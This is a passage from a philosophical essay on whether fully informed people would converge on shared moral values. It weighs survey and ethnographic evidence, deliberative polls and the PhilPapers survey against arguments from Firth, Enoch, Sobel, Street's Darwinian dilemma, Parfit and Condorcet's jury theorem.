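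The larger sample adds less evidence than it seems to. Alfano and colleagues tested their program on 2,436 paragraphs already coded by hand. Human coders had found the value of helping family in 138 of them. The program found 110 of these but also picked out 469 others, so about four in five of its finds were wrong. It also detected fairness in 58% of the original societies, while human coders had found it in 15%. Alfano and colleagues accept that the program overestimates how common the values are. They argue that it probably does so equally everywhere, because moral words are about as frequent in the new societies as in the old ones, so the true figures are probably similar too. Their argument is reasonable, but it rests mostly on the original hand-coding.

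The paragraphs the team then read themselves are more interesting than the totals. Bedouin took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle, and Pashtun parents encouraged their children to steal from other houses as a sign of self-reliance. According to one ethnographer, the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting, and their heroes are healers. The team suggests that in such cases one of the seven values competes with another, and that nobody rejects any of them outright. That seems right about the thieves, whom people admired for their daring. It is harder to see which value overrides bravery in battle among the !Kung.

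Two ethnographers give contradictory accounts of the Navajo. One reports that they believe every debt must be repaid. The other says they recognise no moral duty to return a favour, and recalls that a man thanked him for one by telling him he could do it again some day. Either the Navajo disagreed among themselves or one of the ethnographers misunderstood them, and we can't tell which from a general statement about what "the Navajo" value.

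### Forty years of value surveys

Ethnographies mostly describe a society at one time, but the hope for shared standards is about how people change. The World Values Survey has included many of the same questions in dozens of countries since 1981, so its results can show whether national averages have moved closer together.

Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, political scientists who worked with these surveys, gave a reason to expect that they would. *The interplay of migration and cultural similarity between countries* describes their map of countries. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which include equality and a say in decisions. Inglehart thought that people who grow up poor and insecure value obedience to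 the group, and that people come to care more about choosing their own lives as their countries become richer. Welzel called the values at the freer end "emancipative" and thought they in turn encouraged democracy.

If this is right, countries that become equally rich should come to have similar values. But they would converge because of prosperity, and only partly because of knowledge. For example, a person who stops fearing hunger may change her mind about obedience without having learned anything about it.

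Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tested whether values have converged. They used answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries, collected between 1981 and 2022, to 40 questions asked in every round of a survey. For each question, they scaled the answers from 0 to 1, averaged them by country, and measured how widely the averages were spread. If the spread grows from one round to the next, countries are moving apart.

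The spread in answers grew on 27 of the 40 questions. It grew most on questions about personal freedom, including whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce and abortion can be justified and whether children should learn obedience. On homosexuality, it was 141% larger in the last round than in the first. When Australians and Pakistanis first took part, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did.

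But the overall drift is small. A typical country's distance from the middle of the world's answers grew by about 0.003 per round on the 0-to-1 scale, or less than 0.02 over the whole period. Among 33 countries that took part in all three of the best-covered decades, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but Jackson and Medvedev found no significant change between the 2000s and the 2010s.

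A growing gap also doesn't always mean that people's views are moving in different directions. Canada and Hong Kong were about equally rich in 2000, and both roughly doubled their income per person by 2020. The average answer on whether homosexuality can be justified rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The gap grew by half, although both had become more tolerant. A defender of the hope could say that both are moving toward the same view and that Canada is moving faster. Their answers to another question became more similar. The share of people who named responsibility as an important quality in a child rose from 19% to 52% in Hong Kong and fell from 53% to 47% in Canada.

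But this defence does not fit Pakistan, where support for obedience rose while it fell in Australia. It also does not explain why, on the seven questions where countries moved apart most, average answers in Asia and Africa stayed much the same while those in Europe, Oceania and the Americas became more permissive. Wealth was associated with unusual values in Europe, but Jackson and Medvedev found no significant link in Asia or Africa. They think some societies may have reaffirmed their own traditions as they grew richer and more powerful, though their data cannot show causation.

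Meanwhile, neighbouring countries became more alike. Geographic distance predicted differences in values about twice as well in the last round as in the first. Jackson and Medvedev also found that countries whose citizens agree more with one another tend to differ more from the rest of the world. Swedes and Norwegians have largely come to agree that divorce and abortion can be justified, while people in China and Ghana have formed a consensus around different values. So people can reach wide agreement within a country without countries moving any closer together, and the settled opinion of one society may not predict what everyone will come to think.

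None of this shows that informed people would disagree, because nobody checked what the respondents knew about divorce or euthanasia, or whether they had thought about either before the interview. Forty years of schooling, television and the internet have probably given most countries more information, but also more propaganda. The surveys do count against the simpler hope that trade, travel and mass media would be enough to bring people's values together.

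### Measuring flourishing

People who disagree about divorce might still agree about what makes a life go well. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results of a project that examines this more directly. Interviewers questioned 202,898 people in 22 countries, chosen partly for their cultural and religious variety, and the team plans to survey them every year for five years. In most analyses, a person's flourishing score is the average of twelve answers on a 0-to-10 scale, two each on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Indonesia had the highest average, 8.10, and Japan the lowest, 5.89.

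These numbers cannot show that Indonesians and Japanese share a standard of flourishing, because the researchers had to assume a shared standard to calculate them. They define flourishing as a state in which "all aspects of a person's life are good". They accept that ideas of the good vary between cultures, but think there is enough common ground to start measuring. They may well be right, since few people would rather be ill, lonely and unable to pay for food.

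The index also omits the matters on which the researchers expected the least agreement. They think people in different cultures may agree more about what is good for an individual than about the right kind of community or government, so the index covers only the individual. They also left out spiritual well-being, noting that the world's religions would find it hard to agree on what that is. For a devout person, spiritual well-being may be the most important part of a good life. According to *A brief measure of complete subjective well-being in Germany*, researchers first developed the twelve questions in the United States, taking the main headings from scholarship in several disciplines. Nobody arrived at the questions by asking people around the world what a good life requires, though that doesn't make them parochial.

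Some questions also let people apply their own standards. One asks how far it is true that "I always act to promote good in all circumstances". An inquisitor and the heretic he is questioning might both give themselves a 10, each using his own standard of good, and averaging their scores would hide the difference between those standards.

Country rankings also depend on how much weight each part gets. The index weights all twelve answers equally. Without the two about money, Brazil rises from fifteenth to ninth and Hong Kong drops from eleventh to sixteenth. *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing*, which covers 162 countries between 2009 and 2019, shows a larger effect. Denmark, Finland and Switzerland came top when people placed their lives on an imaginary ladder from the worst possible life to the best. On a composite measure of flourishing that included purpose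 and character, they came thirteenth, twenty-second and twelfth. Anyone who wants to say which countries do best has to decide how much purpose matters compared with satisfaction, and people with different standards will decide differently.

The Global Flourishing Study is more useful for finding out whether similar things help or harm people in different places. In every country where interviewers asked about childhood abuse, people who reported it had lower scores as adults. Other patterns vary a lot between countries. People with jobs scored 1.5 points higher than the unemployed in the United States but only 0.09 higher in Kenya. Married people scored higher than single people in most countries, but lower in India and Tanzania. If one accepts the index, Railton would expect roughly this pattern, in which interests are similar where people are alike and different where their situations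 differ.

Even so, the comparison depends on self-reports, and VanderWeele and colleagues warn that translation and different ways of using a ten-point scale may affect the answers. They advise against treating the order of countries as a ranking. Someone who has never known anything better may also give her life an 8, just as Lonnie, before he drank the milk, would have said with complete confidence that he needed it.

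### What discussion changes

Surveys usually record what people already think, while a deliberative poll is designed to find out what they would think if they knew more. James Fishkin, the political scientist who invented the method, brings together a "mini-public", which Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please* describes as usually around 500 people, carefully selected to represent a nation. They answer a questionnaire, read balanced briefing material, discuss the issue in small groups, put questions to experts and then answer the questionnaire again. Participants typically learn a lot, and those who know the most at the end tend to have changed their views the most.

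One might expect that they also come to agree. List, Luskin and colleagues (2012), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, call unanimity unrealistic and looked for something more modest. Suppose three villagers vote on whether to drain none, half or all of a wetland. Their rankings, from best to worst, are these:

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
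|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | none | half | all |
| Ben | half | all | none |
| Cass | all | none | half |

Ada and Cass prefer draining none to draining half, Ada and Ben prefer half to all, and Ben and Cass prefer all to none. So whatever the village chooses, two of the three will prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this problem in the eighteenth century.

The paradox arises from Cass's preferences. The options run from keeping the whole wetland to keeping none of it. Ada and Ben each have a favourite point on that line and like options less the further they are from it, a pattern political scientists call single-peaked preferences. Cass likes both ends better than the middle, perhaps because she thinks half a drainage scheme would cost nearly as much as a whole one. If the others persuade her that the real question is how much wetland to keep, and she now ranks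 half second and none last, then Ben and Cass prefer half to none, Ada and Ben still prefer half to all, and half wins. The three still have different favourites. As List explains in another paper, unanimity would remove the paradox, but it isn't needed. The economist Duncan Black had shown by 1948 that single-peaked preferences are enough.

List, Luskin and their co-authors compared participants' rankings before and after deliberative polls and found that the rankings came closer to being single-peaked. In other words, people came closer to agreeing on what the choice was about. List and colleagues also report that this was not merely a by-product of greater agreement about what to do. The effect was larger for people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively, which suggests that discussion contributed to it.

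A hopeful naturalist can take some comfort from this result, since well-informed people may at least come to understand their disagreements in the same way and then find terms that a majority accepts. But people can see an issue in the same way without sharing a standard. Ada and Cass can agree that the question is how much wetland to keep and still judge the outcome in opposite ways, because Ada cares most about floods and Cass about next year's harvest. The effect was also smaller on issues that were already prominent, which are often the ones where people have firm views and where the naturalist most needs discussion to work.

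Cass may not even have learned anything. She may have been right that half a scheme would waste money, and dropped a good point because her neighbours found it confusing. Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, criticise the idea that deliberation produces single-peaked preferences by getting people to agree on what is at stake. Such agreement was supposed to be less demanding than consensus and more compatible with pluralism. They argue that its full requirements are also very demanding and leave little room for people who see the issue differently.

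In experiments that Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues reported in 2024, British participants wrote down their opinions on a political question, and a language model drafted statements that it predicted the group would endorse. Participants criticised the drafts, and the model revised them. More than 5,000 people took part, and they generally preferred the model's statements to those written by human mediators. They also tended to be less divided afterwards. This shows that people can often endorse more of a common position than they expect. But the system was built to find statements that people would endorse, and it can do that by leaving out whatever divides them. Villagers could all endorse "The wetland should benefit both villages fairly", for example, and still disagree about how to divide the grain.

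These experiments are a better test of the hope's second step, that learning changes what people want, than of its third. Participants in a deliberative poll come from one country and share most of its institutions, and they usually talk for a few days about policies, not about how to live. If Swedes agree more after discussing pensions for a weekend, that is little evidence of what Swedes and Pakistanis would conclude about obedience after years of study.

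### People who have reflected for a living

Most moral philosophers know the main arguments on every side and have spent much of their working lives looking for mistakes in one another's reasoning. In 2020, David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the PhilPapers survey, which asked philosophers for their views on a hundred questions. They invited 7,685 people, mostly academics in English-speaking countries or people who publish in English, and 1,785 replied.

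On normative ethics, about 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which starts from what a person of good character would do. About 32% favoured deontology, on which some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, and 31% favoured consequentialism, on which only results matter in the end. Respondents could choose more than one view. About 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, so many of these philosophers think there are moral facts to discover but disagree about what they are. This makes Smith's careful but opposed reasoners, Shinger and Shcanlon, more plausible.

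The philosophers agreed more about cases than about theories. If a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one, 63% would divert it and 13% would not. If the only way to stop it is to push a man off a footbridge into its path, 56% would not push him and 22% would. So people who reject one another's theories often reach the same verdict, which is some support for convergence on terms. Parfit hoped for more agreement than this. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that the best versions of the rival theories lead to the same principles, and he compared their defenders to people climbing one mountain from different sides. Most of those defenders have not accepted that their theories converge.

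Philosophers are an unusual sample, though. Most of those who replied had a similar education, which should make them agree more than people in general, but they also build careers on finding fault with accepted views, which should have the opposite effect. An idealised self is also supposed to have more than arguments, and a philosopher may have read widely about virtue but know very little about what it is like to raise five children or run a farm. The survey therefore counts more against Smith's earlier claim that reasoning alone would bring people together than against Railton's view, which relies on experience of what suits people.

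### How far these people are from informed ones

Agreement and disagreement among poorly informed people are both weak evidence of what fully informed people would value. Defenders of convergence can dismiss nearly all the disagreement in these studies because the people concerned were poorly informed, but then they cannot cite the agreement as support. If people in the 60 societies knew too little for their disagreements about revenge and forgiveness to matter, their shared praise of loyalty does not show what informed people would praise.

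Changes in people's answers are better evidence, if we can tell that learning caused them. Deliberative polls come closest to showing this because they question the same people before and after discussion. The World Values Survey has tracked countries for much longer, but too much else happened over those forty years to attribute changes in their answers to learning. Philosophers have reflected the most, but nobody knows how they would have answered before they began, or whether people with certain views are more likely to become philosophers.

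The participants in these studies are a long way from Railton's fully informed A+. A weekend of briefings corrects a few errors about pensions or energy, but it doesn't give anyone the experience of another life, which Sobel thought an idealised self would need. So far, the studies show that discussion often makes a disagreement more orderly and sometimes narrows it. If modest amounts of learning had reliably brought very different people closer together, we could reasonably guess that more learning would bring them closer still.

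Most surveys also don't show whether people who answer differently have different standards. A Pakistani parent who values obedience and an Australian parent who doesn't may both want their children to be safe, respected and able to support a family. Obedience may help a child who will depend on relatives for work and a home more than one who will move away at eighteen. To find out, researchers could describe the same child, with the same prospects, to both parents and ask what would be good for her. They could then give both parents the best evidence on how strict upbringing affects children like her and ask again. If their answers converged, the parents had probably disagreed about facts or circumstances. If their answers still differed after seeing the evidence, that would be much better evidence of different standards than surveys about children in general.

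## Whether agreement makes an ideal good or is evidence that it is

Suppose the two parents, given the same evidence about the same child, did reach the same answer, and that fully informed people everywhere came to agree about what makes a life or a society good. Their agreement might make the ideal good, or it might be evidence that the ideal is good for some other reason. An election works in the first way, since if most voters choose Nora as mayor, she is mayor because they chose her. But if twelve jurors agree that she robbed a bank, their verdict is only evidence of her guilt, and she may still be innocent, because her guilt depends on what she did.

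The claim that agreement makes an ideal good needs different support from the claim that agreement is evidence that it is good. Votes in a properly run election determine who wins, so nobody has to show that voters are reliable judges of the result. Jurors, however, can be wrong about whether a defendant is guilty, so anyone who relies on their verdict needs some reason to think them reliable. Both claims can also hold together, as with an exit poll, which is evidence of a result that the votes create. Agreement among fairly well-informed people today might likewise be evidence of what idealised people would agree on.

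### Firth's observer and Euthyphro's gods

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed, roughly, that an act is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. His ideal observer knows every fact except ethical ones and can vividly imagine what everyone affected goes through. The observer has no stake in the outcome and no special attachment to anyone, reacts consistently, and is otherwise a normal person. Firth left out the ethical facts to avoid circularity. If the observer approved of acts because it already knew they were right, its approval could not explain what makes them right.

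Railton's idealised self advises one person about that person's own good, whereas Firth's ideal observer judges for everybody. Firth defines rightness by how "any" ideal observer would react, which commits him to convergence. If one ideal observer approved of an act and another disapproved, the act would be neither right nor wrong by his definition.

Plato's *Euthyphro* presents the classic difficulty for such theories, which arises even when all the judges agree. Socrates asks Euthyphro what piety is, and Euthyphro answers that it is what the gods love. Socrates replies that the gods quarrel, so the same act could be both pious and impious. Euthyphro then narrows his answer to what all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Euthyphro says the gods love them because they are pious, and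 Socrates points out that the gods' love then can't be what makes the acts pious.

The same question arises about ideal people. Do they want something because it is good, or is it good because they want it? Firth has to say that an ideal observer's reaction is what makes the thing good. The observer can still have reasons that are not ethical facts, so its reaction need not be arbitrary. It approves of a rescue because the rescue keeps a child from drowning, and its approval makes the rescue right. This account is not circular, but it has the drawback that saving the child would not have been right if all ideal observers had watched her drown and felt nothing.

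*Contractarian Constructivism* (1995) accepts a similar answer for right and wrong. On this view, lying is wrong if rational people, choosing rules for living together under suitably idealised conditions, would prohibit it. They consider the command "do not tell lies" and ask whether they have reason to want it as a public rule. They can take into account, for example, how hard it would be to plan anything among liars. They don't ask whether lying is wrong, because there is no fact about that until they agree. If they would choose the command, the statement that lying is wrong is true. The theory leaves open whether each individual has reason to obey the rules, so Hume's knave can act wrongly even when he benefits from cheating.

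Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, classes Railton's account of a person's good with theories that make value depend on attitudes. Railton seems to take the other side, since Lonnie-Plus recommends clear fluids because Lonnie is dehydrated, but this leaves open why dehydration is bad for Lonnie. Street uses the example of Ann, whose fully informed self would want her to want a long life. On Railton's account, a long life is therefore part of Ann's good, but it would stop being so if her attitudes changed so much that even her fully informed self no longer wanted this for her. Whether staying alive is good for Ann thus depends on her informed attitudes, even though facts about her body determine what will keep her alive.

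### Why anyone should idealise

If people's wants make things good, it is not obvious why those wants need improving first. Enoch (2005) presses this objection in *Why idealize?* with the example of a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to charge the watch's battery, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch displayed, the watch could not be wrong, and nobody would have this reason to charge it. Giving people more information likewise makes sense if their wants detect what is good but, according to Enoch, much less sense if their wants make it good.

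One reply is that theories based on actual wants give absurd results. For example, a woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they would be miserable together. Enoch grants, for the sake of argument, that a theory based on idealised wants could get every such case right. He still thinks that adding idealisation only to get the right answers is patching the theory, and that the idealisation needs some further rationale.

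The philosopher David Lewis pointed out that when people are unsure whether something would be good for them, they ordinarily try to imagine it more fully and trust the wants that result. Enoch answers that people do this because they suppose there is something to discover, so the practice supports the view that people detect value through their wants. He allows that a theorist could instead say that ordinary thinking about value is confused and offer a better replacement. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, notes that many defenders of idealisation, including Railton, meant their theories in this spirit, so Enoch's conclusion threatens them less than it first appears.

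Sobel also offers his own rationale for idealisation. Someone who wants to know which ice cream she likes best can clear her palate between samples, taste them in different orders, and make sure that she isn't still tasting toothpaste. These precautions ensure that she is reacting to the ice cream as it really tastes. They don't assume that there is a correct favourite independent of what she likes. Idealisation does the same for other choices by giving a person an accurate idea of what an option would be like, and what an option would be like is an ordinary fact, not a fact about value. If she would lose her desire for something on learning what it is like, then in a sense she never wanted that thing, like the woman in the earlier example, who wants to marry a man who exists only in her imagination.

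Enoch suspects that idealised wants lose their connection to the actual person, whose good was supposed to engage her as she is. Sobel replies that visitors to a town ask locals which restaurants are good, and that it would be odd to refuse the information because the desires it produced would be alien. He adds that someone who wanted to rig a theory to get answers he already believed would be unlikely to choose a procedure whose results are so hard to know.

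Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. In a later talk, the philosopher Dale Dorsey argued that both critics and defenders had overlooked that idealisation can play very different roles in a theory. But the ice cream test still seems to answer the charge that idealising makes no sense unless there is an independent value to detect.

Sobel's defence does not rely on agreement to make anything good, though. If everybody who takes the test prefers chocolate, the others' preference does not make chocolate better for any one taster. Each person's reaction settles only what is good for that person, and their unanimity is either a coincidence or a result of how human taste works. The same would be true if all informed people wanted the same kind of life. Agreement itself can make something good or right only if it concerns a matter that people must settle together,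 such as which rules to adopt. So the claim that agreement creates value is more plausible for convergence of terms than for convergence on an ideal of flourishing, although naturalists most often want to apply it to the latter.

### Agreement on something cruel

Even for shared rules, agreement may not seem to be what makes them good. Street imagines that humans had evolved more like lions. Males would often feel that circumstances called for killing offspring that were not their own, and the mothers would not hold it against the males and would soon accept them as mates. We can add to her example that these lion-people are fully informed, reason flawlessly, and all still approve of the killing. If idealised agreement makes things good, it seems that this killing is good.

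One could object that the agreement is incomplete, because a cub's idealised self would surely want the cub to live. Under Railton's criterion of social rationality, the cub's interest counts heavily, and the killing would probably be wrong. But it would then be wrong because of the rule that all interests count equally, and the adults' agreement would make no difference. The adults might also all agree to reject that rule.

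Firth's observer doesn't clearly help either, because Firth describes it as otherwise normal. A normal lion-person with full information and no stake in the matter might watch the killing calmly. Firth could require the observer to be a normal human, or to be kind. But if he requires kindness because unkind observers give the wrong verdicts, he is choosing the observer by its verdicts, as Mill risked doing.

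Another strategy defines "good" as what actual humans would approve of on reflection. Killing cubs would then be bad even among creatures who approved of it. Street calls this "rigidifying" and thinks it achieves little, because the lion-people can define their own word by their own attitudes and say with equal justification that the killing is good. The two species would mean different things by "good", and nothing independent of both sets of attitudes would make the human meaning the better one.

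A person can accept this result and still protect the cubs, just as people can lock up Caligula. But someone who thinks the killing would be bad no matter how anyone felt about it, even on full reflection, has to give up the claim that agreement makes things good. For her, agreement can only be evidence of what is good, and the example of the lion-people shows that this evidence can mislead.

### Why Parfit needed people to agree

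Derek Parfit held that there are truths about what matters that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. He also thought that people can recognise some of them by thinking carefully, roughly as they recognise simple truths of logic. No instrument can check whether people have this ability. If others who were equally well informed and careful had firmly believed the opposite of what he did, Parfit would have had little reason to think that he could see these truths and they could not.

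Parfit therefore needed to predict what people would believe under ideal conditions. In *On What Matters*, he claimed that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew all the relevant non-evaluative facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free of distorting influences. This agreement would support the assumption that people can recognise truths about what matters, but it would not make their beliefs true. Convergence had a larger role in Smith's early theory, in which nobody would have any reasons without it.

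Much depends on what counts as a distorting influence. Greed and fear are reasonable candidates, because people can identify them without knowing which moral view is correct. Dissent itself can't count as one, because then no disagreement could ever be evidence against the prediction.

Parfit took actual disagreement seriously. The review of *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he wondered whether people would come to agree in ethics as they have in mathematics. According to the same journal's review of *On What Matters, Volume III*, it troubled him that philosophers he considered brilliant were not persuaded by his arguments, and he used that volume to argue that they disagreed less than they seemed to. He claimed that Railton and Allan Gibbard, who had started from quite different theories, nearly agreed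 with him.

His best-known example of convergence, the three moral theories climbing one mountain, has a weakness as evidence. Commentators on the book objected that he had chosen the parts of each tradition that resembled one another and left out parts that would be much harder to reconcile. If so, the agreement of the three theories is unsurprising, because he selected the parts that agree.

### Three judges

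Suppose three judges answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 70% of the time. Their errors are independent, meaning that one judge's mistake doesn't make the others more likely to be wrong. All three are right in 34.3% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and exactly two are right in 44.1% (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. All three are wrong in 2.7% of cases, so a unanimous verdict is right 34.3 times out of 37, or about 93% of the time.

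If the judges always err together, perhaps because two of them copy the third, the majority is right only 70% of the time. They agree on every question, but their agreement is no stronger evidence than one judge's opinion. The table also covers judges who copy in a random half of cases and think for themselves in the rest, and judges who are independent but worse than chance.

| | Majority is right | Unanimous verdict is right |
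|---|---|---|
| Independent, each right 70% of the time | 78.4% | 92.7% |
| Copying half the time, each right 70% | 74.2% | 76.1% |
| Always erring together, each right 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Independent, each right 40% | 35.2% | 22.9% |

Condorcet proved in 1785 that as a group of independent judges grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be right if each judge is better than chance, and almost certain to be wrong if each is worse. Agreement among judges who are worse than chance is therefore evidence against their verdict. If judges copy one another even occasionally, unanimity loses most of its value as evidence, because unanimous verdicts are then so often copied.

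Nobody can fill in these numbers for moral agreement. We can check a doctor's diagnoses against what a later operation finds, but we have no separate record of moral truths to compare with people's moral judgements. So we have to ask what produces the agreement.

Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), asked whether the best explanation of why people's beliefs converge is that the beliefs represent how things are. If two surveyors with different instruments draw the same bend in a river, the best explanation includes the bend. If everyone in a country agrees to drive on the left, the explanation is that drivers need to avoid one another, which they could have done equally well by driving on the right. Williams thought that scientists could hope for the surveyors' kind of convergence. He did not rule out that people's ethical outlooks would converge too, but he thought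 that even then it would be wrong to say that the facts had guided them to agreement.

Some of what naturalists care about passes this test. People all over the world believe that foul water is bad to drink, and they believe it because foul water makes people ill. The medical part of the belief, that foul water causes illness, passes most easily. People also agree that illness is bad, but another possible explanation for this agreement is that creatures who didn't mind being ill left few descendants.

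### The Darwinian dilemma

Street builds this kind of explanation into a general argument, which starts from the claim that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Nearly everywhere, people think they have reason to stay alive, help their relatives, favour their own children over strangers, and return favours. They could have thought the opposite, but creatures who saw a cliff's danger as a reason to jump off it would have died early and left few descendants. Chimpanzees seem to feel a similar pull towards protecting their young and repaying those who groom them. Street thinks evolution shaped simple tendencies to feel that something "calls for" a response, and that people's reflective moral judgements grew out of these tendencies rather than coming from evolution ready-made. She offers this account as a sketch, and her argument depends on its being roughly right.

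She argues against realists, who in her sense think that some things are good independently of all our attitudes, including those we would have on reflection. Realists have to say how evolution's influence on our values relates to these independent truths. If there is no relation, most of our values are probably mistaken. Trusting them would be like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, since we would arrive only by extraordinary luck.

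Street agrees that reflection has changed people's values a great deal, but this doesn't show that it can correct evolution's influence on them. People can only test some of their values against others, so if evolution has distorted the whole set, they are correcting bad judgements with bad judgements.

The realist can instead say that evolution favoured people who recognised the truth about value. Parfit suggested that humans may have been selected for their ability to respond to reasons, as cheetahs were selected for speed. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a simpler one, on which people who felt they should care for their children did so, and therefore left more descendants. The simpler hypothesis explains the same values without assuming that they are true. It also explains some values that many people now reject, such as the widespread tendency to treat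 outsiders worse than one's own group. And it is much less clear how recognising an independent truth about value would help an animal survive than how recognising a fire or a predator would.

If Street is right, the agreement that Curry and his colleagues found in 60 societies is like the agreement of judges who copy. Even if the societies had no contact with one another, their members inherited much the same tendencies from the same ancestors. Those tendencies could explain nearly all the favourable judgements about helping family, returning favours and being brave, so we would expect these judgements whether or not such things were independently good.

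Street concludes that value depends on people's attitudes, not that nothing is good. That would explain how evolution, by shaping those attitudes, also shaped what is valuable. So her argument weakens agreement as evidence of independent value and leads back to theories on which attitudes make things good, for which the lion-people are an awkward case. It does little harm to Railton's account of a person's good, which she classes with those theories. It is a greater threat to naturalists who think goodness is a natural fact that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. Street argues that they only postpone the problem, since they still have to explain how creatures with our history came to pick out the right natural fact.

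### What the realist replies can save

Some realists defend the view that evolution tracked the truth. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to this view are flawed and that it is less implausible than most people have assumed. If evolution did track the truth, our ancestors were better than chance at recognising what is good, and agreement among their descendants is some evidence that what they agree on is good. It would still be weaker evidence than independent agreement, because people who inherit the same fairly reliable tendency are like one fairly reliable judge rather than many.

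Other realists say that evolution could have led people to true values without tracking them. *Darwin and moral realism* argues by cases, which the claim that pain is usually bad can illustrate. If the claim is true, evolution gave people a true belief by making them dislike pain, but it did so because pain usually accompanies injury, not because the belief was true. If the claim is false, people are badly mistaken about value, and a realist should admit it. On this argument, the dilemma adds nothing to realists' existing worries in either case. Enoch later defended a similar reply, which assumes that survival is at least somewhat good.

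Street would object that these replies assume the values in dispute. *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018) answers that she is asking for the wrong sort of explanation. A constitutive explanation would show that people are reliable about value because of what value is, for example because their attitudes create it. A substantive explanation starts from some claims about what is good and shows that, if they are true, people's history has led them to mostly correct beliefs about value. Realists can give a substantive explanation, and people have nothing better in other fields. For example, nobody can show that eyesight is reliable without relying on something someone has seen.

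This is a fair defence of a realist's right to go on believing that pain is bad, but it doesn't restore agreement's value as evidence, because the lion-people can make the same argument. They can assume that killing a rival's cubs is good, note that evolution made them approve of it, and conclude that evolution has led them to the truth. If humans are entitled to reject that argument, they must have some reason to think the killing is bad other than the number of humans who think so, since the lion-people are just as unanimous.

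### Different starting points

In science, the most convincing agreement comes from methods that have little in common. In the early twentieth century, many physicists still doubted that atoms existed. The physicist Jean Perrin collected about a dozen ways of estimating how many molecules there are in a fixed amount of any substance, using phenomena as different as the jiggling of tiny particles in water, the blue of the sky and radioactive decay. The results were close. Such different methods were unlikely to share the same error, so the match was very hard to explain unless molecules existed.

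Moral agreement would be strong evidence to the extent that it resembled Perrin's. People would have to start from very different values and reach their conclusions through different arguments and experiences, without one group having conquered, taught or paid the others. The evidence would be stronger if the conclusion went against their interests, since bargaining couldn't then explain it. Suppose slaveholders, monks and nomads who had never met all came to think, for their own reasons, that nobody may own another person. This would be better evidence than many societies praising parental love, because no obvious shared tendency pushes people towards rejecting slavery. Street observes that many people are coming to reject the idea that outsiders deserve worse treatment. Evolved loyalty to one's group can't explain that change, but trade, war and the growing power of former outsiders might.

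Even so, the slaveholders, monks and nomads would all be human, and perhaps all humans are capable of a sympathy that gradually turns them against slavery. To rule out this explanation of their agreement, we would want agreement from creatures with a different history. If the lion-people, after long reflection, came to share the human view of killing cubs, it would be hard to explain that by human ancestry. But there is less reason to expect agreement the more the starting points differ, as Hubin argued about people who care for others and people who want them to suffer.

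Railton can rely on agreement among humans alone if the question is what is good for human beings, because their shared nature is part of what makes the answer true. Agreement among informed people from many cultures would therefore be good evidence about human interests, even if it was very weak evidence about value that holds for every possible creature.

### If the disagreement lasted

Lasting disagreement among ideal people would most damage theories on which agreement makes things good or right, such as Firth's. On the theory described in *Contractarian Constructivism*, lying would not be wrong if the idealised contractors could not agree on a rule about it. Disagreement would not damage Sobel's theory of well-being, since people who know exactly what every flavour tastes like can still like different ones.

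If agreement is only evidence, disagreement can't make a good ideal bad, any more than a divided jury can make a guilty person innocent, but it can make people less sure that the ideal is good. When two of the three independent judges disagree with the third, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single judge. And if a thousand equally well-informed people remained evenly divided however long they reflected, it would be hard to believe that each was right 70% of the time, because about 700 of them should then have agreed.

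Some disagreements would not matter even for Parfit. In *Responses* (2017), he holds that some questions about what matters are indeterminate and have no answer. He also often calls several things "best" when none is worse than any other. A life of prayer and a life of travel might both be best in this sense, and two informed people who chose differently need not think each other mistaken. An ideal of flourishing that allowed for both lives could survive their disagreement more easily than one that ranked either life first.

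Williams's test applies to dissenters as well. A slaveholder who defends slavery has an obvious motive, so we can explain his opinion without supposing that he has noticed something the abolitionists missed. His opinion should therefore count for little. Shinger and Shcanlon, Smith's two careful philosophers, are harder to dismiss, because neither profits from his view. If such people still disagreed after all their factual errors were corrected, someone could still believe that there is a single true ideal, but she would have little reason to be confident that her own ideal was the true one.

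## Whether an optimal ideal can be called good

Suppose informed people everywhere came to favour the same ideal of how to live. A naturalist could report, on good evidence, that this ideal satisfies people's interests better than any alternative. A critic could accept this and still ask why anyone should judge ideals by how well they satisfy interests. If the naturalist answers that societies that judge ideals this way last longer, the critic can ask why lasting is good. Each answer shows that the ideal is optimal, meaning best by some measure, but not why anyone should accept that measure.

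The objection is hard to dismiss because the critic accepts all the naturalist's facts. Replying that everybody already uses the measure doesn't help, since the critic can ask whether they should.

### One estate, four measures

People who call a society optimal may be using very different measures. One is reproductive fitness, or success in leaving descendants. Another is efficiency, which means wasting nothing, so even a 12 and 0 split of the villages' grain is efficient. A third is stability, which means that the society tends to survive shocks and attempts to change it. A fourth is how well the society satisfies the interests of the people it affects, counting everyone equally, which is what Railton's social rationality measures.

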